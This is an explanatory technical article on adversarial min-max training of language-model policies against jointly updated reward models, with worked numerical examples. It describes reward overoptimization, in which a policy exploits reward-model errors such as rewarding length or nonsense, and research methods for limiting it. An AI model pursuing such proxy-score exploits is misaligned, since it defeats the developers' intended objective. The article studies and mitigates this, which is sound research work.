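# Adversarial min-max games between language-model policies and reward models

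## Why a fixed reward model misjudges the policy trained on it

Adversarial min-max games between language-model policies and reward models are a family of methods for training language models on human preferences. The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reward model* is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers usually fit the reward model once, freeze it, and train the policy to score highly. But a reward model that predicts human choices well when training begins often predicts them badly by the end. The adversarial methods are meant to address this well-documented failure by training the reward model alongside the policy. While the policy trains towards higher scores, the reward model trains to score the policy's responses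 lower relative to baseline responses, such as answers written by experts.

### How comparisons become scores

The usual practice is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They started from a model fine-tuned to imitate human-written summaries, called the *reference policy*. Hired labellers then picked the better summary from pairs summarizing the same post. The researchers fitted a reward model to these picks and used reinforcement learning to move the policy towards summaries with high scores. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation.

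A comparison yields a winner and no number, so something has to link picks to scores. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which makes the probability of a pick depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training the reward model $r$ minimises the *preference loss*, the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all comparisons, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other response.

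*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), includes a real preference pair. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human rater preferred that answer. If a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of 0.82 for the rater's choice and a loss of 0.20 on this pair. With the scores swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70.

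Adding 10 to both of the original scores leaves the difference at 1.5 and the loss at 0.20, so the shifted reward model fits every comparison exactly as well as the original. The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt, so scores of 12 on one prompt and 3 on another carry no information about which answer is better. The zero point is a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

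### Training the policy on the scores

The policy then trains on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference policy. It is zero when the two agree, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues used this *KL penalty* to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep responses close to those in the reward model's training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already shown that policies that drifted further earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

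The most common algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes those that score higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. It also clips each update to limit how far one step can move the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the score and minimises the preference loss on the comparisons directly. The substitution works because the objective above has an exact solution:

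$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Under this formula, a reward error changes the policy only if it differs between responses to the same prompt. If the reward model adds 10 to every response to a prompt, the extra factor cancels and the policy is unchanged. If it overrates one response by 1 point, the odds of that response are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

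*Best-of-n sampling* selects for high scores without changing any weights, by drawing $n$ responses and keeping the one that scores highest. Researchers like it for experiments because its divergence from the reference policy has a conventional formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

### Drift and selection

The labelled pairs come mostly from the reference policy and other early models. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more labels on the reference policy's responses would not fix this. A reward model has limited capacity and generally cannot reproduce human preferences everywhere. Even with unlimited data from the reference policy, it would learn the best approximation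 for that policy's responses, which is usually not the best one for a later policy's responses. A reward model that could represent human preferences exactly would not have this problem, given enough data.

A toy problem illustrates the point. An action is a point on a plane, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs from the starting policy well, but its accuracy on pairs from the current policy fell quickly during training, and the true reward rose for a while and then dropped. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reaches the same conclusion mathematically: even with infinite data, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy produced the responses.

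The loss of accuracy can be large. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), a preference model trained on responses from several other language models agreed with human assessors on only 56% of pairs from the model it had to judge. For comparison, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the Reddit summaries. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that leading reward models also made crude errors, such as giving high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

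Training favours responses with high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The errors in the scores of favoured responses therefore tend to be overestimates. They would do limited damage if they were as likely to hurt a response as to help it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse the simplest case, where the score is true quality plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores 2 points above average gets, on average, 1 of those points from quality and 1 from noise.

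In this simple case, though, more optimisation still improves responses, even as their quality falls further short of the score. Quality declines only if its relation to the score shifts as training changes the policy. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They attribute most of the decline in their experiments to this kind of failure.

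A fixed reward model does not always become less accurate as the policy trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on problems with an answer key and checked the reward against the key on 25,600 of the policy's own answers. The gap between reward and true accuracy stayed between −0.04 and −0.06, so the reward slightly underestimated accuracy throughout the run. However, the run lasted 100 steps and used questions with definite answers, while open-ended writing gives a policy more ways to produce answers that look good but aren't.

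### Measuring the gap between proxy and gold

Seeing when training goes wrong requires knowing the true quality of thousands of responses at many points in a run, and human judgement at that scale is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold reward*, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. The policy trains to raise the score of one of these smaller models, the *proxy reward*. Because the gold model costs little to run, they could plot both rewards throughout training.

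At first the two rise together. Then the gold reward flattens and falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. *Overoptimization* is training past that turning point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

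The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ the later damage, and each method has its own values for both. For best-of-n, the peak comes at $d = a/2b$. The best-of-n curve, chosen from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, also predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. A larger policy started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

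The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward at any given divergence was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty amounted to stopping early. They warn that this may depend on their training settings, and Ackermann and colleagues did get a better gold reward from PPO by tuning the penalty.

Average rewards can hide errors that are visible in individual answers, such as those to one riddle from the experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best of 10 selected the correct answer, "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best of 100 selected a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Best of 30,000 selected an answer about potholes, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model therefore makes mistakes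 too, and a high gold reward does not guarantee that a human would approve of the answer.

Stiennon and colleagues also found evidence of this in human judgements. They trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the policies' summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

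Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% over this 500-fold range. The exact form is still open, because $\log M$ fits nearly as well for the smallest proxy, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fits far worse.

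They also prove a ceiling in a simplified model where the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of gold rewards, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, increasing it further no longer raises the upper bound.

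### Fresh labels, or the policy's own samples

The usual remedy is to keep collecting human judgments as the policy changes. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches, gathering new ones on the latest model's responses before each round of tuning. Meta's later *CharacterFlywheel* project (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) went through 15 generations of a social chat model, feeding new annotations and user traffic into the cycle. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curve that splitting a run of length $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, should add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, and the extra rounds don't reduce the losses from random noise.

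Collecting new labels takes time and money, so researchers have looked for ways to update the reward model without them. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 63% to 74%, as judged by a gold model. The reweighting may account for only part of the gain, because the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised PPO's win rate from 60% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 72%.

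Adversarial training instead builds new preference pairs from the policy's own samples. For a prompt with a trusted answer, the current policy generates a response, and the reward model learns to score that response below the trusted answer. Each update therefore trains the reward model on the policy's current outputs without new human judgements of them. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) is an early method of this kind.

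This sets up a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a small example, each side has two options. The numbers are what the policy gains and the reward model loses.

| | Policy option 1 | Policy option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model option A | 2 | 1 |
| Reward model option B | 4 | 0 |

The policy's best reply to A yields 2 and its best reply to B yields 4, so the reward model does best to pick A, the row where the best reply yields less. This calculation is called "min-max" because it takes the minimum, over one side's options, of the maximum that the other side can then reach. The cell with 2 is also a *saddle point*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own option. If the policy switched, its score would drop to 1, and if the reward model switched, its loss would rise to 4. Some tables have no saddle point, and in those, two sides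 that keep choosing the best reply to each other's last move will cycle through the same options without settling.

In the language-model version, the payoff is the *score gap*, the mean score of the policy's samples minus the mean score of the baseline responses. The reward model could lower this gap without limit by reducing the scores of everything the policy writes, regardless of quality, so the full objective also includes the preference loss, which penalises the reward model for disagreeing with the human comparisons.

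The new pairs assume that the policy's sample is worse than the trusted answer, which nobody has checked. This is plausible early in training, when the policy is weak. Once the policy sometimes writes the better response, some of the new pairs train the reward model to prefer the worse one. The method still needs the assumption. The ceiling of Aouad and colleagues applies however one fits a reward model to a given set of comparisons, so in their setting a game on the same comparisons can bring the policy closer to the ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling. Going higher takes extra information, which here can only come from the trusted answers and the belief that they are better.

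## Writing down the objective of the game

The score gap and the preference loss combine into a single objective, which the policy $\pi$ maximises and the reward model $r$ minimises:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \Big\{\, \eta\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(x,y')]}_{\text{score gap}} \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) \;+\; \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(r)}_{\text{preference loss}} \Big\}$$

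The averages run over both prompts and responses. The *baseline policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is whatever produces the baseline responses. The *adversarial weight* $\eta$ sets how much the score gap counts relative to the preference loss, and setting $\beta$ to zero removes the KL penalty. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. Other papers put a coefficient on the preference loss instead, and a large coefficient corresponds to a small $\eta$.

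Only the score gap depends on both players, since the KL penalty depends only on the policy and the preference loss only on the reward model. The policy is therefore trained as in ordinary RLHF, except that the reward changes during training, and the reward model is trained as in ordinary reward modelling, with the score gap as an extra term.

### What each term does

With $\eta = 0$, the reward model fits only the comparisons, so it can give any score to a response unlike those in the data. When $\eta$ is positive, the objective selects the reward model least favourable to the policy's current responses from among those that fit the comparisons about equally well. A policy can then do well only with responses that all of these reward models rate highly.

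The preference loss depends only on score differences, so without a baseline the reward model could lower the objective indefinitely by reducing every score by the same amount, and the policy would learn nothing from it. Subtracting the baseline's score cancels such a shift. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) give this reason for the subtraction in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

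A second reason comes from work on control problems. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes absolute pessimism, which cautiously estimates a policy's own value, from relative pessimism, which cautiously estimates its advantage over the baseline. In the task where the two differed most, the relative version beat the baseline with weights on fitting the data from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only within a narrow range. The wider range would be more useful to a developer who cannot test many settings.

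Without the preference loss, the reward model could mark down anything that differs from the baseline. The policy could then be sure of avoiding a lower score only by copying the baseline exactly, which makes the gap zero under every reward model. Cheng and colleagues point out that their game reduces to this kind of imitation when they remove the data-fitting term. The score gap then works like the loss of a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to tell real data from another network's samples. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* also notes the resemblance but calls it inexact, because nothing limits how steeply a reward model's scores may change between similar responses.

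Researchers disagree about the KL penalty. It measures only how far probabilities have moved from the reference policy, and a response that is common under that policy may never appear in the comparison data. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that, for DPO and related methods, keeping the policy close to the initial model does not provide enough pessimism to stop it from favouring poor responses that the data barely covers.

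In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) drop the KL penalty, arguing that the game already provides the needed caution. They trained 1-billion-parameter policies on Reddit summaries and had a larger language model compare the results with human summaries. PPO policies trained with an ordinary reward model won 40.2% of comparisons with the KL penalty and 7.2% without it. Those trained with an adversarially trained reward model won 36.0% with the penalty and 40.8% without it. The game therefore replaced the penalty in this experiment, and the policy ended up much further from the reference policy (a divergence of 114 against 9.2). However, the best adversarial result was only 0.6 points above the best ordinary one.

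### A game with three responses

Suppose a single prompt has three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. People compared *a* with *b* ten times and preferred *a* seven times. Nobody compared *c* with either. The baseline response is *a*, scores must lie between 0 and 3, $\eta$ is 0.1, and there is no KL penalty.

Write $m$ for the margin $r(a) - r(b)$. The preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.7\log\sigma(m) - 0.3\log\sigma(-m)$$

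and its minimum is where $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, which gives $m = \log(7/3) \approx 0.85$. This is the answer that ordinary reward modelling would return. It leaves the score of *c* completely open.

Now let the policy always answer *b*. The score gap is $r(b) - r(a) = -m$, so the reward model minimises $-\eta m + \mathcal{L}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(m) = 0.7 + \eta = 0.8, \qquad m = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

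The reward model now behaves as if people had preferred *a* in eight out of ten comparisons. Widening the margin beyond 0.85 raises its preference loss slightly, from 0.61 to 0.64, but the larger score gap more than offsets this increase.

If the policy always answers *c*, the reward model lowers the score of *c* to 0 and raises the score of *a* to 3. The score of *b* stays below that of *a* by the best-fitting margin, which puts it at about 2.15. The preference loss remains at its minimum because no comparison involves *c* and the scores of *a* and *b* move together.

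| Policy always answers | Margin of *a* over *b* | Score of *c* | Score gap | Preference loss | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.85 | any | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| *b* | 1.39 | any | −1.39 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| *c* | 0.85 | 0 | −3 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The policy maximizes the objective, so its best choice is *a*. Mixing in *b* or *c* would only let the reward model lower the objective by giving them lower scores.

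Without bounds on the scores, the game can lack a finite optimum. For the policy that answers *b*, the margin that solves $\sigma(m) = 0.7 + \eta$ grows as $\eta$ rises towards 0.3, and from 0.3 on there is no finite solution. For the policy that answers *c*, there is no finite optimum at any positive $\eta$. One alternative to bounds, which *Adversarial Preference Optimization* adopts for stability, is to put the score gap through the same log-sigmoid function as the preference loss, so that the pull on the scores weakens as the gap widens. The condition for the policy that answers *b* then becomes $\sigma(m) = (0.7+\eta)/(1+\eta)$, which has a finite solution for every $\eta$. The score of *c* would still drift downwards without limit, but more and more slowly.

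### Coverage and quality

This calculation does not use the true quality of *c*. If *c* had been the best of the three responses, the reward model would still have given it a score of 0 and the policy would still have avoided it. In a separate three-response example from Liu and colleagues, the response missing from the data is also the worst one, so penalising it is right. The game penalises a lack of *coverage*, meaning that the comparisons provide little information about the responses a policy produces, and those comparisons are its only source of information about quality.

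A *pessimistic reward model* fits the comparisons but gives low scores to responses they cover poorly. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the general tradeoff, in which pessimism reduces overestimation but adds underestimation. This tradeoff is reasonable because training makes overrated responses common, while underrated ones stay rare. Underrating a good response still means missing an improvement, which can be large when the best responses are unlike anything people have compared.

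In return, the requirements on the data are weaker. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains this with a choice between options that have been tried different numbers of times. Picking the option with the highest estimated reward is safe only if every option has enough trials, since any of them could be overrated by chance. Picking the option with the highest lower confidence bound requires enough trials of only one good option.

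For preference data, Zhan and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient that Liu and colleagues also use. Write $\Delta_r(y,y')$ for the score difference $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ and $\Delta_*$ for the same difference under the true reward. Then

$$C(\pi) = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\Delta_*(y,y') - \Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\text{data}}\big[(\Delta_*(y,y') - \Delta_r(y,y'))^2\big]}}\right\}$$

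The numerator is a reward model's average error when it compares the policy with the baseline, and the denominator is its typical error on the labelled pairs. If $C$ is small, a reward model that is accurate on the data must also be accurate about this policy. In the example, $C$ is 0 for the policy that answers *a*, because that policy is the baseline. It is 1 for the policy that answers *b*, because the data contain exactly the comparison between *b* and *a*, and infinite for the policy that answers *c*.

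Liu and colleagues prove that the policy from their game does nearly as well as any competitor with finite coverage. The possible shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, and grows with $C^2 + 1$. It also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ for scores between 0 and $R$, which is about 14 for $R = 1$ and about 445 for $R = 3$. With constants this large, the theorem is more useful for showing what the shortfall depends on than for predicting the outcome of a real run. The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly.

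The example gives each response a separate score, which makes coverage look more all-or-nothing than it is. A neural network scores responses by features they share, so comparisons between *a* and *b* also constrain its score for a *c* that resembles them. The coefficient reflects this because it is computed only over errors that some available reward model could make. A more flexible reward model can make more kinds of error, so it needs more data to cover the same policy.

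### Choosing the baseline responses

The existing methods differ most visibly in their baselines. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* uses golden answers, which annotators write or approve for each prompt. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses from the comparisons, and Xu and colleagues use samples from the reference policy. In *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) allow either the preferred or the rejected responses, and average over both in their experiments.

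A good baseline gives the policy a floor. Suppose that the reward model can represent the true reward $r^*$ and that the policy could copy the baseline if it wanted to. Copying makes the score gap zero, so it guarantees an objective of at least $\min_r \mathcal{L}(r)$. The policy with the best worst case must do at least as well against every reward model, including $r^*$. Without a KL penalty, this gives

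$$\text{true score gap} \;\ge\; -\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(r^*) - \min_r \mathcal{L}(r)}{\eta}$$

The numerator is how much worse the true reward fits this sample of comparisons than the best-fitting reward model does, and it shrinks as the data grow. A larger $\eta$ raises the floor by keeping the policy closer to the baseline. Cheng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for control problems, where unlimited data make the floor exactly zero for any weight.

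Caution can lead to worse answers when the baseline is poor. If the baseline in the example is *b*, the reward model responds to a policy that always answers *a* by shrinking the margin until $\sigma(m) = 0.7 - \eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the margin is still positive, at 0.41, so the policy still does best by always answering *a*. Above $\eta = 0.2$ the reward model can cancel the margin, and the policy does best by answering *a* with probability $0.2/\eta$ and *b* otherwise. At $\eta = 1$ it answers *a* only a fifth of the time, although people preferred *a* in seven comparisons out of ten.

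The comparisons should also cover the baseline. If *c* were the baseline, the reward model would raise the score of *c* to 3 as freely as it lowered it before, and the policy would learn to answer *c* only because someone had chosen it as the baseline. A developer may want this when the baseline consists of expert answers, but it is undesirable if the answers were chosen merely for convenience.

Preferred responses avoid the problem because each belongs to a labelled pair. The general requirement is that no response be much more likely under the baseline than in the comparison data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) criticises the method of Liu and colleagues on this point, since a developer may not know how the data arose. It proposes a form of pessimism that does not need that knowledge.

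### Which player moves first

In the objective above, the policy moves first by committing to a distribution over responses. The reward model then picks the least favourable scores for that distribution. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader must anticipate the follower's reply. Cheng et al. and Ji et al. both make the policy the leader because they want a policy that performs well in the worst case.

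Xu and colleagues reverse the order by choosing the reward model first, taking into account that a policy will then be optimised against it. That reward model can later be used in other training. Under suitable conditions the game has the same value in either order, but the resulting behaviour can differ.

The three responses show how they can differ. With *a* as the baseline again, a reward model that moves first only has to ensure that no response scores above *a*. The margin stays at 0.85, and the objective is 0.61 for any score of *c* up to that of *a*. The reward model may therefore leave *c* tied with *a*, and a policy trained on those scores could answer *c* without scoring lower. This cannot happen when the policy moves first, because the reward model would respond to any use of *c* by lowering *c*'s score.

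A KL penalty breaks the tie because it makes the policy's best reply put some probability on every response the reference policy might give. As long as the reference policy sometimes answers *c*, the reward model gains by lowering *c*'s score. This benefit is separate from keeping the policy close to where it started, and it is easy to overlook when deciding whether to drop the penalty.

Most implementations alternate small updates to the policy and the reward model instead of computing a full best response for either one. This only approximates solving the game in either order, min-max or max-min, and can leave the two players cycling.

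### A loss or a confidence set

The objective holds the reward model to the data with a loss, so the reward model can always buy a lower score gap by fitting the comparisons a little worse. Zhan and colleagues use a hard limit instead. They find the reward model that makes the observed choices most likely, keep every reward model whose log-likelihood is within a fixed slack $\zeta$ of it, and let the adversary choose freely from this *confidence set*:

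$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\,:\;N\mathcal{L}(r)\,\le\, N\min\mathcal{L}\,+\,\zeta}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(x,y')]\Big)$$

With a slack of $\zeta = 1$, the set contains every reward model under which the observed choices are at least $1/e$, or 37%, as likely as under the best-fitting one. For the ten comparisons of *a* and *b*, that allows any margin between about −0.08 and 1.91.

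The set includes reward models in which *b* is slightly better than *a*, so the outcome depends on the baseline. If *a* is the baseline, the policy answers *a*. If *b* is the baseline, switching to *a* has a worst case of −0.08, so the policy stays with *b*. The weighted loss with $\eta = 0.1$ led to *a* under either baseline. Seven wins out of ten is weak evidence, and under the hard limit it is not enough to move the policy away from the baseline.

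*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses a similar set for reward models that are linear in known features, where the set is an ellipsoid around the fitted parameters. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding the worst member of the set is computationally hard for neural networks, and they suggest turning the limit into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier. This gives the weighted loss with a particular $\eta$. For example, when the policy always answers *b*, $\eta = 0.1$ gives the same reward model as a slack of 0.28.

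The correspondence holds for one policy at a time. With a fixed $\eta$, the slack that the reward model uses changes with the policy and drops to zero when the policy answers *c*, so the level of statistical confidence is not fixed. Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ in their analysis, so that the adversary's influence shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

### Other games with similar names

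Several methods describe alignment as an adversarial or two-player game and mean something else by it. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the adversary is a second language model that writes prompts. It looks for prompts on which the policy's responses score badly, and the policy trains to answer them better:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - D(x)\Big]$$

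Here $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts, and $D$ is a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones. Without $D$, the adversary could settle on a single worst prompt. The reward model $r$ is fixed, so if it overrates some kind of response, the policy can exploit that error on new prompts as well as old ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also train a model to write prompts in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, but their attacker does not need a reward model. It scores highly when its rewritten prompt raises the policy's probability of giving a response that people rejected, relative to one they preferred. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, this training cut the share of outputs flagged by a safety classifier from 5.88% to 0.43%, while DPO alone cut it to 2.12%. A developer could reasonably combine this method with updating the reward model, since the first extends the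 range of prompts that a policy handles well and the second corrects the scores of responses.

In a third family, which includes *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, two policies compete under a fixed preference model. Each policy produces a response, the preference model gives the probability that people would prefer one to the other, and each policy tries to raise its own win rate. The main advantage of this approach is that it can represent preferences that no set of scores can. If people prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, no scores can reproduce all three preferences, but the game still has a solution in which each policy chooses randomly among the three responses. However, both players are policies, so the game does not correct errors in the preference model.

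Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. Their adversary chooses a competing policy and can also shift the preference probabilities within a limited distance of the estimated ones. This closely resembles the confidence-set version of the reward-model game, but it uses win rates instead of scores, and the developer may set the limit by judgement as well as from the data. In summarization tests, outside language models preferred the resulting policy to one trained under fixed preferences in five of six configurations.

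## Alternating updates of the reward model and the policy

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023; *Findings of the ACL*, 2024) alternates between training the reward model and training the policy. In each round, it trains the reward model on samples from the current policy, then freezes the reward model's weights and trains the policy on its scores. This alternates less often than switching after every small update, but it lets developers reuse ordinary training code for both models.

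### From a constrained game to two ranking losses

The method starts from hard limits on both players. The policy maximises the score gap, with golden answers as the baseline, and the reward model minimises it, subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \epsilon_1, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r) \le \epsilon_2$$

Here $P$ is the probability that people prefer one response to another, and $Q_r$ is the reward model's Bradley-Terry prediction of that probability. The first limit keeps the policy near the reference policy, and the second keeps the reward model near human preferences.

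Applying the log-sigmoid function to the score gap, pair by pair, gives a Bradley-Terry loss with the golden answer $y_g$ as the winner and the sample $y_s$ as the loser:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gold}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_g) - r(x,y_s)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model were trained on the raw score gap, the gradient on the scores would have a magnitude of 1 for every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the magnitude is 0.88 when the sample scores 2 points above the golden answer, 0.5 when they tie, and 0.12 when the golden answer is 2 points ahead. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the reward model still ranks wrongly.

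Using this loss in place of the raw score gap also means the game is no longer exactly zero-sum, because the policy still maximises the plain score while the reward model minimises a curved function of score differences. If the policy's samples became indistinguishable from the golden answers, the raw score gap would be zero under every reward model and would have no effect on training. The Bradley-Terry loss would still push the reward model towards giving all responses the same score, because in pairs of any two given responses, each would be the golden answer equally often. This would shrink score differences that reflect real differences in quality. A small policy paired with a much stronger model's answers is far from that point.

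The limit on the reward model becomes a penalty with a weight $\lambda$, which is a Lagrange multiplier. The penalty then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r) = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log Q_r]$$

The first part depends only on people's preferences, so it makes no difference to the reward model's training. The second part, estimated from the human comparisons, is the preference loss. In the earlier example with three responses, stretching a prediction from 0.7 to 0.8 raised the preference loss by 0.028, and the KL divergence between those two probabilities is also 0.028. The reward model's full objective is therefore a sum of two ranking losses:

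$$\min_r\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gold}}(r) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

A developer can choose $\lambda$ but usually cannot tell which limit $\epsilon_2$ it enforces. That depends on how consistent people's preferences are, which is hard to estimate because most datasets have only one label per pair.

In terms of the adversarial weight, $\lambda$ is $1/\eta$. The example settings in the released code for *Adversarial Preference Optimization* give the golden pairs a weight of 0.1, which corresponds to $\eta = 0.1$. In the three-response example, with *a* as the golden answer and a policy that always answers *b*, the game in effect adds one win for *a* to every ten human judgements, so the reward model behaves as if people had preferred *a* eight times out of eleven instead of seven out of ten.

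### One round of training

A round has four steps:

1. The current policy generates four responses to each prompt that has a golden answer. Each response forms a pair with that answer.
2. A new reward model starts from the pretrained weights of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and trains for one pass on these pairs and the human comparisons.
3. The policy generates four responses to each prompt in a separate, larger set without golden answers, and the reward model scores them.
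4. The policy trains on the scored responses, and the next round begins with samples from the updated policy.

The policy stopped improving in the third round when the researchers carried the reward model's weights over from one round to the next instead of restarting the model each time.

The researchers tried three methods for the fourth step. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the best-scoring response of the four. RRHF (rank responses to align language models with human feedback) trains the policy to make higher-scoring responses more probable than lower-scoring ones and to imitate the best one. DPO normally learns from human comparisons, but here it learns from pairs of the policy's own samples, labeled by preference according to the reward model's scores. The researchers left out PPO because it needed more computation than they had, and they list its absence as a limitation.

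All three methods use the scores only to rank responses to the same prompt. A reward model that exaggerates the differences between responses but ranks them correctly would therefore do no harm here, though it could under PPO, where the size of a score also affects the update.

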